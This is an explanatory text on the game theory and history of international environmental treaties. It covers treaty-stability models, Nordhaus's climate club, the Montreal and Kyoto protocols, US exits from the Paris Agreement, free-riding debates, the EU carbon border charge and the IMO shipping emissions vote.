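Some critics objected that the simulations in Barrett's 1994 article allowed emissions to fall below zero, which is impossible in a model with no way to remove pollution from the air. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, ruled out negative emissions and found that his main results survived, including the possibility of large treaties. Eichner and Pethig (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, point out that the large treaties in this line of work require emissions to reach zero. If every state keeps emitting, a stable treaty has at most four members.

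Karp and Simon raised a deeper objection, to the cost formulas that earlier studies had assumed. In all of them, the cost of each further unit of abatement rose at a steady or increasing rate. Karp and Simon proved that under this assumption, if each unit of abatement is worth the same, no stable treaty has more than three members. But they saw no good reason to assume that costs rise this way. A country may use up its cheap options, face a steep rise in cost and then reach a technology, such as solar power, that it can expand at nearly constant cost. If the cost curve flattens in the right place, a treaty of any size can be stable, even one with every state. One more member then makes it worthwhile for the whole group to adopt the new technology, so a state that stays out loses a great deal of abatement by the others.

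In Karp and Simon's example, the flattening has to be extreme. For a treaty of all ten states to hold, the cost of each further unit of abatement must rise 64 times more slowly beyond the level that nine members would choose. When the tenth state joined, every member would increase its abatement from 9 units to 73. The treaty of three would also remain stable, so states might settle on it instead. Karp and Simon acknowledge that stability can be sensitive to the exact numbers. They show that large treaties are possible without penalties, but not that they are likely. They also mention several laboratory experiments that moderately supported the prediction of low participation.

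Differences in size among states raise the average carbon price without a treaty more than they improve what a treaty can achieve. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated the price per ton of carbon dioxide that each country would set if it considered only its own damage. If a ton causes $25 of damage worldwide and each country's damage is proportional to the size of its economy, a country with a fifth of world output would charge $5. The average price would be 10 percent of the efficient level with ten equal countries, but about 12 percent with the actual distribution of output, because large economies bear more of the damage they cause. When countries differ in size, the stable groups are pairs, with the largest country joining the second largest and so on down the list. Nordhaus suggested that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

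Payments can't hold together a treaty among identical states. Each of the nine remaining members loses 8.5 when the tenth leaves, so they would be better off paying it 3.5 each, or 31.5 in total, to stay. But every other member could make the same demand. Each would get 81.5 as the only outsider, so satisfying all ten would take 815, and the full treaty yields only 500. Payments can do more when states differ, for example when a rich country that values a stable climate pays for cheap emissions cuts in a poor one. Barrett nevertheless concluded that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain.

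Dividing the gains also creates instability. Nordhaus imagined three regions that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two can vote for a split of 110, 110 and 80, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. He saw the same weakness in the Kyoto Protocol's national emission quotas, since any allowance given to one country came from another. This was one reason he preferred a single carbon price for all members.

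Another possible remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only if enough states join. If the ten-state treaty required all ten, a state that stayed out would get 9.5 instead of the 81.5 it would get without the clause, so it would join. But if the tenth state refused, the other nine would do better by dropping the clause.

Kováč and Schmidt explain why they might wait instead. In their model, countries that fail to sign a long-term agreement can negotiate again in the next round. Suppose the nine expect the tenth to join next time. Each loses 32 in the current round by waiting, but the larger treaty then brings it 8.5 more in every later round, so it is ahead after four of those rounds. The tenth state gains nothing by causing the delay. Large and valuable treaties can therefore be stable if governments are patient. But the argument depends on what governments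 expect of one another, and Kováč and Schmidt say the results of such models are sensitive to small changes in how countries negotiate.

Harstad reaches a similar result in a different way. In his model, a treaty limits emissions but leaves investment in clean technology to each country. If an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. A short agreement discourages investment, because a country with more clean technology will have to accept larger cuts at the next negotiation. The prospect of lower investment makes staying out less attractive. Harstad finds that a treaty that also controlled investment would have few members, because it would remove this threat.

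International trade can make treaties larger without making them more useful. In Eichner and Pethig's model, countries trade fossil fuel and consumer goods, and a stable treaty may have many more members than in the basic model. However many members it has, world emissions are only slightly lower than with no treaty. The model is simple and assumes identical countries, but it illustrates why having many signatories is poor evidence that a treaty works.

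All of these models assume that damage increases gradually. States face different incentives under a treaty to avoid crossing a known catastrophic threshold, because a state that leaves could bring disaster on itself too.

### When a penalty works

A penalty keeps a member in the treaty if the member would lose at least as much from the penalty as it would gain by leaving. In the ten-state example, a penalty of 4 is enough for a treaty of five states, while a treaty of all ten needs a penalty of 31.5. As Barrett observed, a penalty that works never has to be used, so it need not harm anyone. But it works only if a state considering leaving believes the others would impose it, and they are likely to do so only if it is in their interest.

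The same penalty can enforce the rules among members. Barrett reasoned that the worst a member is likely to do is behave like an outsider, so a penalty that deters leaving will also deter violations. This assumes that the other members notice the violation. In the ten-state treaty, a member that secretly abates 1 unit instead of 10 gains 40.5, more than it would gain by leaving openly, because the other nine don't reduce their abatement in response.

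Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties from external ones. With internal penalties, members of a climate treaty can punish a defector only by cutting their own emissions less, which harms them too. An external penalty disrupts another relationship the defector values, such as trade. Members of a whaling treaty, for example, could put tariffs on goods from a country that kept hunting whales. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relied on trade restrictions.

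External penalties often also hurt the states that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices in Europe. A modest tariff can instead benefit the states that impose it. If a large group of countries taxes imports from an outsider, the outsider may have to lower its prices to keep selling to them. The importing countries then gain at the outsider's expense, so they have a reason to impose the tariff even if it never persuades the outsider to join.

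### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus built his proposal on this effect. In economics, a club is a voluntary group whose members pay dues for benefits they can deny to others. The dues of his climate club are a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Each member may reach it with a tax, tradable permits or both. Members also charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on everything they import from non-members.

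The tariff applies to all imports, regardless of how much carbon went into each product. Many economists had proposed duties based on carbon content, the approach of the European Union's carbon border charge. Nordhaus found such duties complicated and too weak to persuade countries to join, because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. The United States, for instance, emits a great deal of carbon dioxide by burning coal for electricity but exports less than 1 percent of its power. A tariff on all imports puts pressure on a country over its total emissions. It also avoids the need to work out the emissions behind every traded product, which Barrett had pointed out nobody can do.

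Nordhaus estimated the effects with a model that divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins the club only if joining makes it better off. He counted a club as stable only if no region or group of regions could gain by changing its decision. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts, but with small trade penalties, a large coalition that made large cuts was stable. He reported that a relatively low tariff would bring high participation for carbon prices up to $50 per ton.

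Nordhaus's figures for the United States show the incentive to leave. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, American withdrawal would add about 800 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and cause $16 billion of damage to other countries. The United States would bear only about $4 of the damage from each ton. If its abatement cost rises steadily from $4 to $25 per ton, leaving would save it roughly $12 billion and cost it $3 billion in extra climate damage, a net gain of $8 billion to $9 billion. Nordhaus put the cost of facing a 2 percent tariff from all other regions at $10 billion. On these numbers, the tariff would cost the United States slightly more than it would gain by leaving, so it would stay in.

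Across all 15 regions, the damage each would do to others by staying out totals $124 billion a year, and the cost each would bear for staying out totals $102 billion. Nordhaus considered this a surprisingly good match for such a crude instrument. The match is looser for individual regions because some trade a lot and emit little, while others do the opposite.

### Trade law, retaliation and higher carbon prices

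A uniform tariff on non-members would conflict with existing trade agreements, which restrict the use of tariffs to penalize how a country produces its goods. Penalties under these agreements are also meant to be proportional to the offense. Nordhaus conceded this and advised amending national and international trade law to explicitly permit such tariffs within a climate treaty, rather than looking for a loophole. Barrett had noted that the Montreal Protocol's restrictions also seemed to break the rule against discrimination between trading partners, but no country had complained to the World Trade Organization. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tariff on all imports would affect far more trade than a ban on a few chemicals.

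Retaliation is a more serious danger. If outsiders respond with tariffs, members may lose more than they gain, and the threat that keeps countries in the club stops being credible. Nordhaus's amendments would also forbid retaliation against members that use the tariff. This would not solve the problem, because the countries that expect to pay the tariff would have to accept the amendments or obey them unwillingly. A powerful outsider can also use trade threats against an agreement, as the United States did in 2025 before a vote on a charge for shipping emissions.

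The club may also be unfair to countries that have little to gain from it. Barrett argued that states should use sanctions only against free riders, and that a country with no interest in protecting the environment is not a free rider. He thought that penalties often need to be combined with payments that cover poorer countries' costs. Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income and require them to join once they become richer. The exemption weakens the club little where emissions are low, but it leaves a growing gap if exempt countries industrialize before they reach the threshold.

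Starting the club is a different problem, because a small club can't do much harm to outsiders, which can sell their goods elsewhere. Barrett described joining a treaty with trade sanctions as a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt, so countries can get stuck outside as easily as inside. Nordhaus's more hopeful estimates imply that the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as the only member, because of what it would earn from the tariff. That figure is hard to believe if other countries would retaliate against a single state that taxed all its imports. Nordhaus also assumed that governments pursue national economic welfare, and left aside ideology and party politics, which can keep a country out of a club that would benefit it.

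The most serious limit on tariff penalties is that they become less effective as the carbon price rises. In Nordhaus's model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cuts, so doubling the price at least quadruples what a country saves by leaving. The United States would gain between $8 billion and $9 billion by leaving at a price of $25 per ton, about $34 billion at $50, and about $135 billion at $100, while the harm from a 2 percent tariff would stay near $10 billion. Members could raise the tariff, but they benefit from it only up to a point, after which more expensive imports hurt them too. Nordhaus's central estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $24, and he cited others as high as $100. If the higher figures are right, a small tariff can support a carbon price that is much better than none, but well below the price the damage would justify.

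## What leading states did about ozone and climate

Governments wrote trade penalties into the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and every state in the world has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have no such penalties, and no group of governments has yet built a climate club like Nordhaus's. The United States never ratified Kyoto and has left Paris twice. Penalties explain only part of this difference in participation, because the United States also expected to gain far more from protecting the ozone layer than from slowing climate change.

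### Montreal, a treaty worth keeping alone

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialized countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely.

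The United States was one of the largest producers and users of CFCs, so it could have done a lot of damage by staying out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the treaty was worth to Americans. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the EPA's figures with an estimate for the Kyoto Protocol by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of dollars.

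| Treaty and who complies | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members | 12 | 325 | −313 |

Cutting CFCs was a harmony game for the United States, meaning that it stood to gain from cutting whatever other countries did. The EPA's estimates put the benefit of acting alone at 65 times the cost. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, more than five million by 2165. Nobody can forecast that far ahead with much confidence, but acting alone would still have paid if the EPA had overestimated the benefits by a factor of fifty. Defecting while other countries complied would have saved the United States $21 billion, but it would have come out ahead only if its own cuts then brought Americans less than 2 percent of the benefit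 the EPA expected from acting alone.

The cost of limiting CFCs was low partly because chemical companies could make substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could sell the replacements.

Other countries had more reason to defect. Few households in China or India owned a refrigerator, and both countries could have built CFC industries large enough to cancel the cuts elsewhere. They would have gained cheap refrigeration and perhaps an export business, if factories had moved there from countries that had joined the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's members therefore agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and later to stop importing products that contained them. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992 as members were about to extend the ban to products.

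The members also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the industrialized members agreed to a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Paying made sense for the United States. The EPA put the country's net gain at $2.2 trillion more if everyone complied than if it acted alone, while the whole fund has paid out only several billion dollars in three decades. Most poorer countries faced the trade ban and the offer of money at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their decision to join.

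Every state has since ratified the protocol and its amendments of the 1990s, including the 1999 amendment, which had only 11 members when Finus counted them. The trade-off between a deep treaty and a broad one therefore weakened as substitutes became cheaper and the fund paid for them. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

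### Illegal CFCs from eastern China

The treaty did not stop all cheating. Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam makers told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

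Chinese authorities inspected factories and destroyed illegal stocks. World emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the cheating began.

The defectors in this case were companies, and no other state had to impose a trade penalty on China. Publicity seems to have been enough to stop them, probably because the Chinese government gained very little from letting some foam makers save money on chemicals. But detection took about six years, even though the gas spreads around the world and a few stations can measure it, so a defection that leaves no trace in the air could last much longer.

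### Kyoto and the countries that left

Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, even if every member complied. By that estimate, joining would have left the country worse off whatever the others did. The protocol also set no emission limits for China or India. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

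The estimate leaves out much of what a later, stricter treaty might have achieved, and other economists put the damage from climate change higher. But it helps explain why the United States led on ozone and refused on climate. The Senate did approve a treaty that protects the climate when American companies stood to gain from it. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts hydrofluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers of newer coolants supported the amendment, and members will restrict trade with countries that stay out.

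Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were 17 percent above that level. The rules required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 percent added. This penalty applied only to members, so Canada could avoid it by leaving. The government gave notice in December 2011, and the exit took effect a year later. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mainly to buy emission credits abroad. No member imposed a tariff or any other penalty outside the treaty.

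Kent also argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Japan and Russia gave similar reasons for refusing targets in the protocol's second period. These are some of the clearest cases of governments blaming their own absence on another state's. The governments also had other reasons for their decisions, so American defection may have been a cause, an excuse or some of each.

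Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period, from 2008 to 2012, met their targets, nine of them with the help of foreign credits. Much of the reduction had come from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc before anyone signed the protocol. Studies that compare members with similar non-members disagree about how much the protocol itself cut emissions, but even the higher estimates are far below what solving climate change would require. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that it cut members' domestic emissions by about 7 percent but didn't reduce the emissions caused by what their people consumed, because imports made up the difference. Nada Maamoun (2019) also found a cut of about 7 percent, while Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found little evidence of any.

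### Paris and the American exits

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. The agreement legally requires countries to submit pledges and report their progress, but not to meet the pledges. A committee reviews compliance but has no power to punish countries. In the treaty model's terms, governments chose a broad and shallow treaty, and hoped that each round of pledges would encourage stronger pledges in the next.

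Donald Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* explained that the earliest legal exit date was November 4, 2020, the day after the next presidential election. The United States left on that day, and Joe Biden brought it back on February 19, 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on January 20, 2025. The United Nations received notice a week later, and the exit took effect on January 27, 2026. The second withdrawal took a year from notice because the longer waiting period had applied only in the agreement's early years.

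On January 7, 2026, Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 United Nations climate convention, under which both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were adopted. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. Leaving the convention could matter more than either exit from Paris, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

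A government that leaves the Paris Agreement avoids little more than reporting requirements and criticism, since the agreement would not have forced it to cut emissions. It gains more by dropping its domestic climate policies, which it can also do as a member. Luke Kemp (2017) therefore argued that a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the agreement than inside it.

### Whether defection spread

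The main fear in 2017 was that other states would respond to the US withdrawal by doing less. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues (2020), in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, studied this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors follow set rules and respond to one another. The 162 actors were the European Union and 161 countries outside it. Every five years, each actor pledged what it was willing to do anyway, plus an adjustment for what the others promised and delivered. The strength of this adjustment, which they called reciprocity, was set between 0 and 1. At 0.5, an actor cut its emissions by an extra half a percentage point for each extra point of cuts it expected or saw from the others. It gave little weight to promises from countries that had not yet kept any.

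A simplified calculation shows why reciprocity matters. Suppose the United States produces 15 percent of emissions and cancels a cut of 10 percentage points, which adds 1.5 points to the world total. If reciprocity is 0.5 and countries fully trust one another's reports, the other countries would each cut 1.3 points less, because they respond to one another as well as to the United States. If reciprocity is 0.9, each would cut 5.7 points less, and their reaction would add about three times as much to world emissions as the original defection.

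Sælen and colleagues ran simulations with more than a million combinations of assumptions, in which the United States either never withdrew or was absent for one or two presidential terms. If countries never weakened their pledges, 0.64 percent of the runs without a withdrawal kept emissions within a generous budget for 2°C of warming. The share fell to 0.33 percent with a one-term absence and 0.12 percent with a two-term absence. They caution that these figures are not probabilities, because nobody knows which assumptions are most realistic. To reach the target anyway, the other countries had to add more than one percentage point to each five-year pledge for each term the United States was absent. In an optimistic case, the withdrawal at first affected mostly American emissions, but after about 2040 it raised other countries' emissions more than American ones.

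In all these runs, countries do more when others do more, as in a stag hunt. Sælen and colleagues left out the opposite response, found in many economic models of climate policy, in which a country does less when others do more. If that response dominates, an American exit would lead others to cut emissions slightly more. The simulation can therefore show how far defection would spread among states that reciprocate, but not whether real states reciprocate.

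Some experimental evidence suggests that individuals reciprocate. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked people how much they would give to a common project for each amount the others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, while about a third gave nothing regardless of what others gave. In an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues (2007), one member of each group, the leader, contributed first, and the rest saw the amount before choosing. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one, though followers tended to give less than the leader. These results are weak evidence about governments, because students playing for small sums do not face elections or pressure to protect a coal industry.

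Public opinion offers a closer test, since a government might copy another only if its voters approve. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. A foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if the pledge did not depend on other countries acting. A leading state that waits for the others may therefore lose much of its influence over them.

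American leadership may matter more to climate clubs than American membership. Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, simulated clubs of willing countries with the United States as a leader, a follower or a permanent outsider. The clubs did considerably worse without American leadership. Whether the United States might join as a follower or would always stay outside made less difference.

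Other states' response to the first US exit from the Paris agreement looks better than in the pessimistic simulations. In *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018) predicted that the exit would not undermine other states' pledges, because domestic politics now drove climate policy. No other state left the agreement while the United States was out. In September 2020, six weeks before the exit took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. Japan and South Korea announced carbon neutrality targets for 2050 the following month. These governments may have expected the United States to return, so their pledges do not show how they would respond to a permanent exit.

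Urpelainen and Van de Graaf were more worried about money, and events partly justified their concern. Barack Obama had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. He had paid $1 billion, and Trump withheld the rest. Many poor countries had made part of their climate pledges conditional on such help.

The second exit came at a worse time because new pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only about 60 parties, with 63 percent of world emissions, had submitted or announced theirs, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. China offered to cut emissions 7 to 10 percent from their peak, which many analysts considered too little. The Programme also estimated that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The slow and weak pledges fit the idea that defection spreads,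 but many governments had also missed the previous deadline, when the United States was about to return.

A single year's emissions are also a poor guide to which governments are defecting. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project. The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026) notes that this would be the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020. The European Union, which stayed in the agreement and charges for carbon, is on course for a fall of 1.5 percent, as Anews reported in *Iran war disruption expected to curb global fossil fuel emissions, scientists say* (2026). That is barely more than the 1.3 percent fall in the United States, which left the agreement. India's emissions are rising faster than their average of 3.5 percent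 a year over the past decade, mostly because its economy is growing. The war involving Iran also disrupted oil supplies and cut emissions from oil by 1.9 percent.

The climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended without an overall political agreement, although governments adopted separate decisions on finance, adaptation and technology. The dispute was only partly about free riding. Governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but the final draft in Antalya did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among the parties that rejected the draft, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

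Observers disagree about who was to blame for the failure to reach an agreement at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group of parties blocked language on fossil fuels and a larger group then refused to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out while many developing countries were ready to accept the draft. Because the talks run by consensus, either side could stop the agreement. Neither account traces the failure to the American exit, and similar disputes had delayed earlier conferences.

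### Free riding or domestic conflict

If states do not respond much to one another, free riding may be the wrong explanation for weak climate policy. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2018) argues this using policy records, archives and interviews with officials. It finds that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, and with or without a treaty to stop free riding. It argues that the main conflict is within each country, between groups that would lose from climate policy, such as coal companies and their workers, and groups that would gain. The Senate's 1997 vote fits this view, since American energy companies and unions had campaigned against an agreement. But the Senate also demanded that developing countries accept limits, which fits a fear of free riding, and Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same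 behavior.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the evidence tests predictions that standard models of free riding do not make, namely that states copy one another's policies or do nothing without a treaty. The basic treaty model from the previous section shows that they are right. In that model, a state outside the treaty cuts emissions by one unit, whether the others cut by one or by ten. It free rides by cutting less than would be best for the world, and a study that looked only for reactions to other states would miss this. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answered that supporters of the free-riding theory still lacked evidence for it.

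Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, found a prediction that the theory does make. As in Nordhaus's calculation, a government that considers only its own country's damage sets a carbon price in proportion to the country's size. With size measured by population, the price is

τᵢ = Pᵢ · b′(A),

where Pᵢ is the country's population and b′(A) is the benefit to one person of one more unit of emission cuts, given the world's total cuts A. The benefit is the same for everyone in the model, so a country with thirty times as many people should charge thirty times as much. If governments cared equally about people everywhere, population would make no difference.

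In 2020 Sweden taxed carbon at more than $100 a ton, while the United States, with more than thirty times Sweden's population, had no national carbon price. Schmidt and colleagues found that larger countries did not generally have higher carbon prices that year, even after allowing for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors. They concluded that industry lobbying, fear of losing business to foreign competitors and weak public support may explain poor policies better than free riding does. They also cite a survey in which climate experts and negotiators called opposition from special interests the most important obstacle and ranked free riding below most others.

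This evidence counts against free riding as the main explanation, but it covers only carbon prices. Governments also cut emissions with regulations and subsidies, and large countries may rely on these more. *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, a study of pledges made before the Paris conference, reached the opposite result. It found that countries with a small interest in the problem, measured mainly by national income and past emissions, pledged disproportionately less, as Olson's argument predicts. A government can make a pledge without acting on it, so the carbon prices deserve somewhat more weight. The two explanations can also both be true, because a coal company that opposes a carbon tax has a better argument if other countries will get most of the benefit.

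### How clean energy became cheap

Governments can avoid part of this conflict if cutting emissions becomes cheap enough. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a measure cost a state 4 and returned 3 to each of two states, so neither adopted it alone. If the cost falls to 2, a state gains 1 by adopting the measure alone and the dilemma becomes a harmony game.

The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 4.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF, a research company, reported that the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from about $800 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 to $115 in 2024. Cheap batteries make solar power more useful by storing it for the evening, and they lower the price of electric cars.

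Solar panel prices fell largely because manufacturers learned from making more. Each doubling of the total number produced has cut the price by about a fifth, so three doublings nearly halve it. Early buyers therefore paid for reductions that everyone else later enjoyed. Germany did this in the 2000s by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, long before solar could compete with coal.

China then became the main manufacturer of solar panels. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had invested more than $50 billion in solar manufacturing since 2011, ten times as much as Europe, and held over 80 percent of world capacity at every stage of production. Its government wanted exports, jobs and less dependence on imported oil and gas. China acted like the leading state in Olson's argument, except that most of its benefit was commercial. A country could therefore do a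 great deal to stabilize the climate without making sacrifices for that purpose.

In the Global Carbon Project's 2026 figures, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met about two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand. The project judged that clean energy was still growing too slowly for a lasting fall in emissions, and coal emissions rose by 0.6 percent. Owners of working coal plants do not close them just because solar power is cheap, and cheap solar power does little to cut emissions from cement or long flights. The growth of clean energy also creates new conflicts over which countries get the factories. The United States has placed tariffs on Chinese solar panels since 2012, which protects American producers but makes each ton of emissions more expensive for Americans to cut.

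### Europe's border charge

Where clean production still costs more, a country with a high carbon price may lose business to countries with a low one. To prevent this, the European Union charges importers of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity under its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The charge took effect in January 2026, after a two-year trial in which importers only reported emissions. Suppose making a ton of steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide, European permits cost €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the exporting country already charges €10. At the full rate, the importer pays 2 × (80 − 10) = €140 per ton of steel. If the exporting country raises its own carbon price to €80, the importer pays no border charge and the exporting country's government collects the money instead.

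This gives other governments a reason to introduce carbon prices, and several have moved toward them. In 2025, Turkey passed a law for a carbon market and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminum. Both also had domestic reasons, so the European charge only partly explains these changes. The charge will also be small at first, because Europe still gives its own producers most of their permits free and will not finish phasing this out until 2034.

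The charge is also much narrower than Nordhaus's tariff on all imports. Schmidt and colleagues consider a border charge suitable if governments mainly fear foreign competition, and trade sanctions better if governments mainly free ride. Their results favor the border charge.

Many exporting countries nevertheless see the European Union's carbon border levy as a penalty. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2025, and Chatterjee and Kung report that developing countries in Antalya complained about its effects on them. The United States used its trade power more directly, and in a joint statement on trade in August 2025 the EU promised to work on more flexibility for American companies. A penalty on defectors is therefore weakest against the large states whose defection matters most.

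### The shipping vote

A leading state can also use penalties against countries that want to cooperate. Ships produce nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly outside any country's territory. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 for the draft Net-Zero Framework. It would have required large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel or pay for emissions above two limits, at $100 a ton for smaller breaches and $380 for larger ones. The money would have gone to a fund to reward clean ships and help developing countries. The framework would have set the first worldwide price on greenhouse gas emissions, even for ships from countries that voted against it.

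The members still had to adopt the rules formally that October. Before the meeting, the American government threatened supporters with sanctions, visa restrictions and extra port fees. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and the members agreed by 57 votes to 49. The motion would have failed if only five countries had voted no instead of yes. Some of those in favor of delay were oil producers with their own reasons, and others had doubts about the cost of shipping, so the vote does not show exactly how many countries the threats influenced.

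The framework came through negotiations in September 2026 largely intact despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But members put off adoption again at the decisive meeting in London in early December. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reported that most countries still supported the two limits and the fund, and blamed the delay on a handful. An observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) named the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia as the main opponents. Panama and Liberia matter because much of the world's fleet sails under their flags.

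The members did approve a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text would begin with one limit and add the other at an unspecified date. Instead of paying a penalty into the fund, a shipping company that exceeded the limit could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return. This would leave less money for small island states, which had wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions and had accepted the framework as a compromise.

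The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the meeting had made tangible progress, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Tuvalu's minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. The talks resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply with any new rules until about 2030.

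## When fear of a shared catastrophe makes restraint pay

Most of the treaty models so far assume gradual damage. Barrett showed that fear of a sudden catastrophe can make climate cooperation much easier, and several researchers have since made a similar argument about superintelligence. They disagree about how large the danger has to be and whether a state should still race once its rival has started.

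### A known tipping point

Barrett (2013) considered a climate that changes abruptly when total emissions pass a certain level. If governments know that level, and the catastrophe would cost them far more than avoiding it, each has good reason to do its part as long as the others do theirs. A state that did less would push emissions past the threshold and suffer the consequences itself. The treaty only has to settle how much each state does. But Barrett found that treaties usually fail if avoiding the catastrophe is barely worth the cost, or if nobody knows where the threshold is.

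Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested the argument on students in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool, of either kind, paid €0.05 to every player. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

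If every player gives 15 chips, starting with the cheap ones, each spends €6. A player who instead gave nothing would save that €6 but lose €15, so nobody gains by defecting. If nobody contributes, a single player can add at most 20 chips, far short of the threshold, so joint defection is also an equilibrium. The threshold therefore makes the problem similar to a stag hunt.

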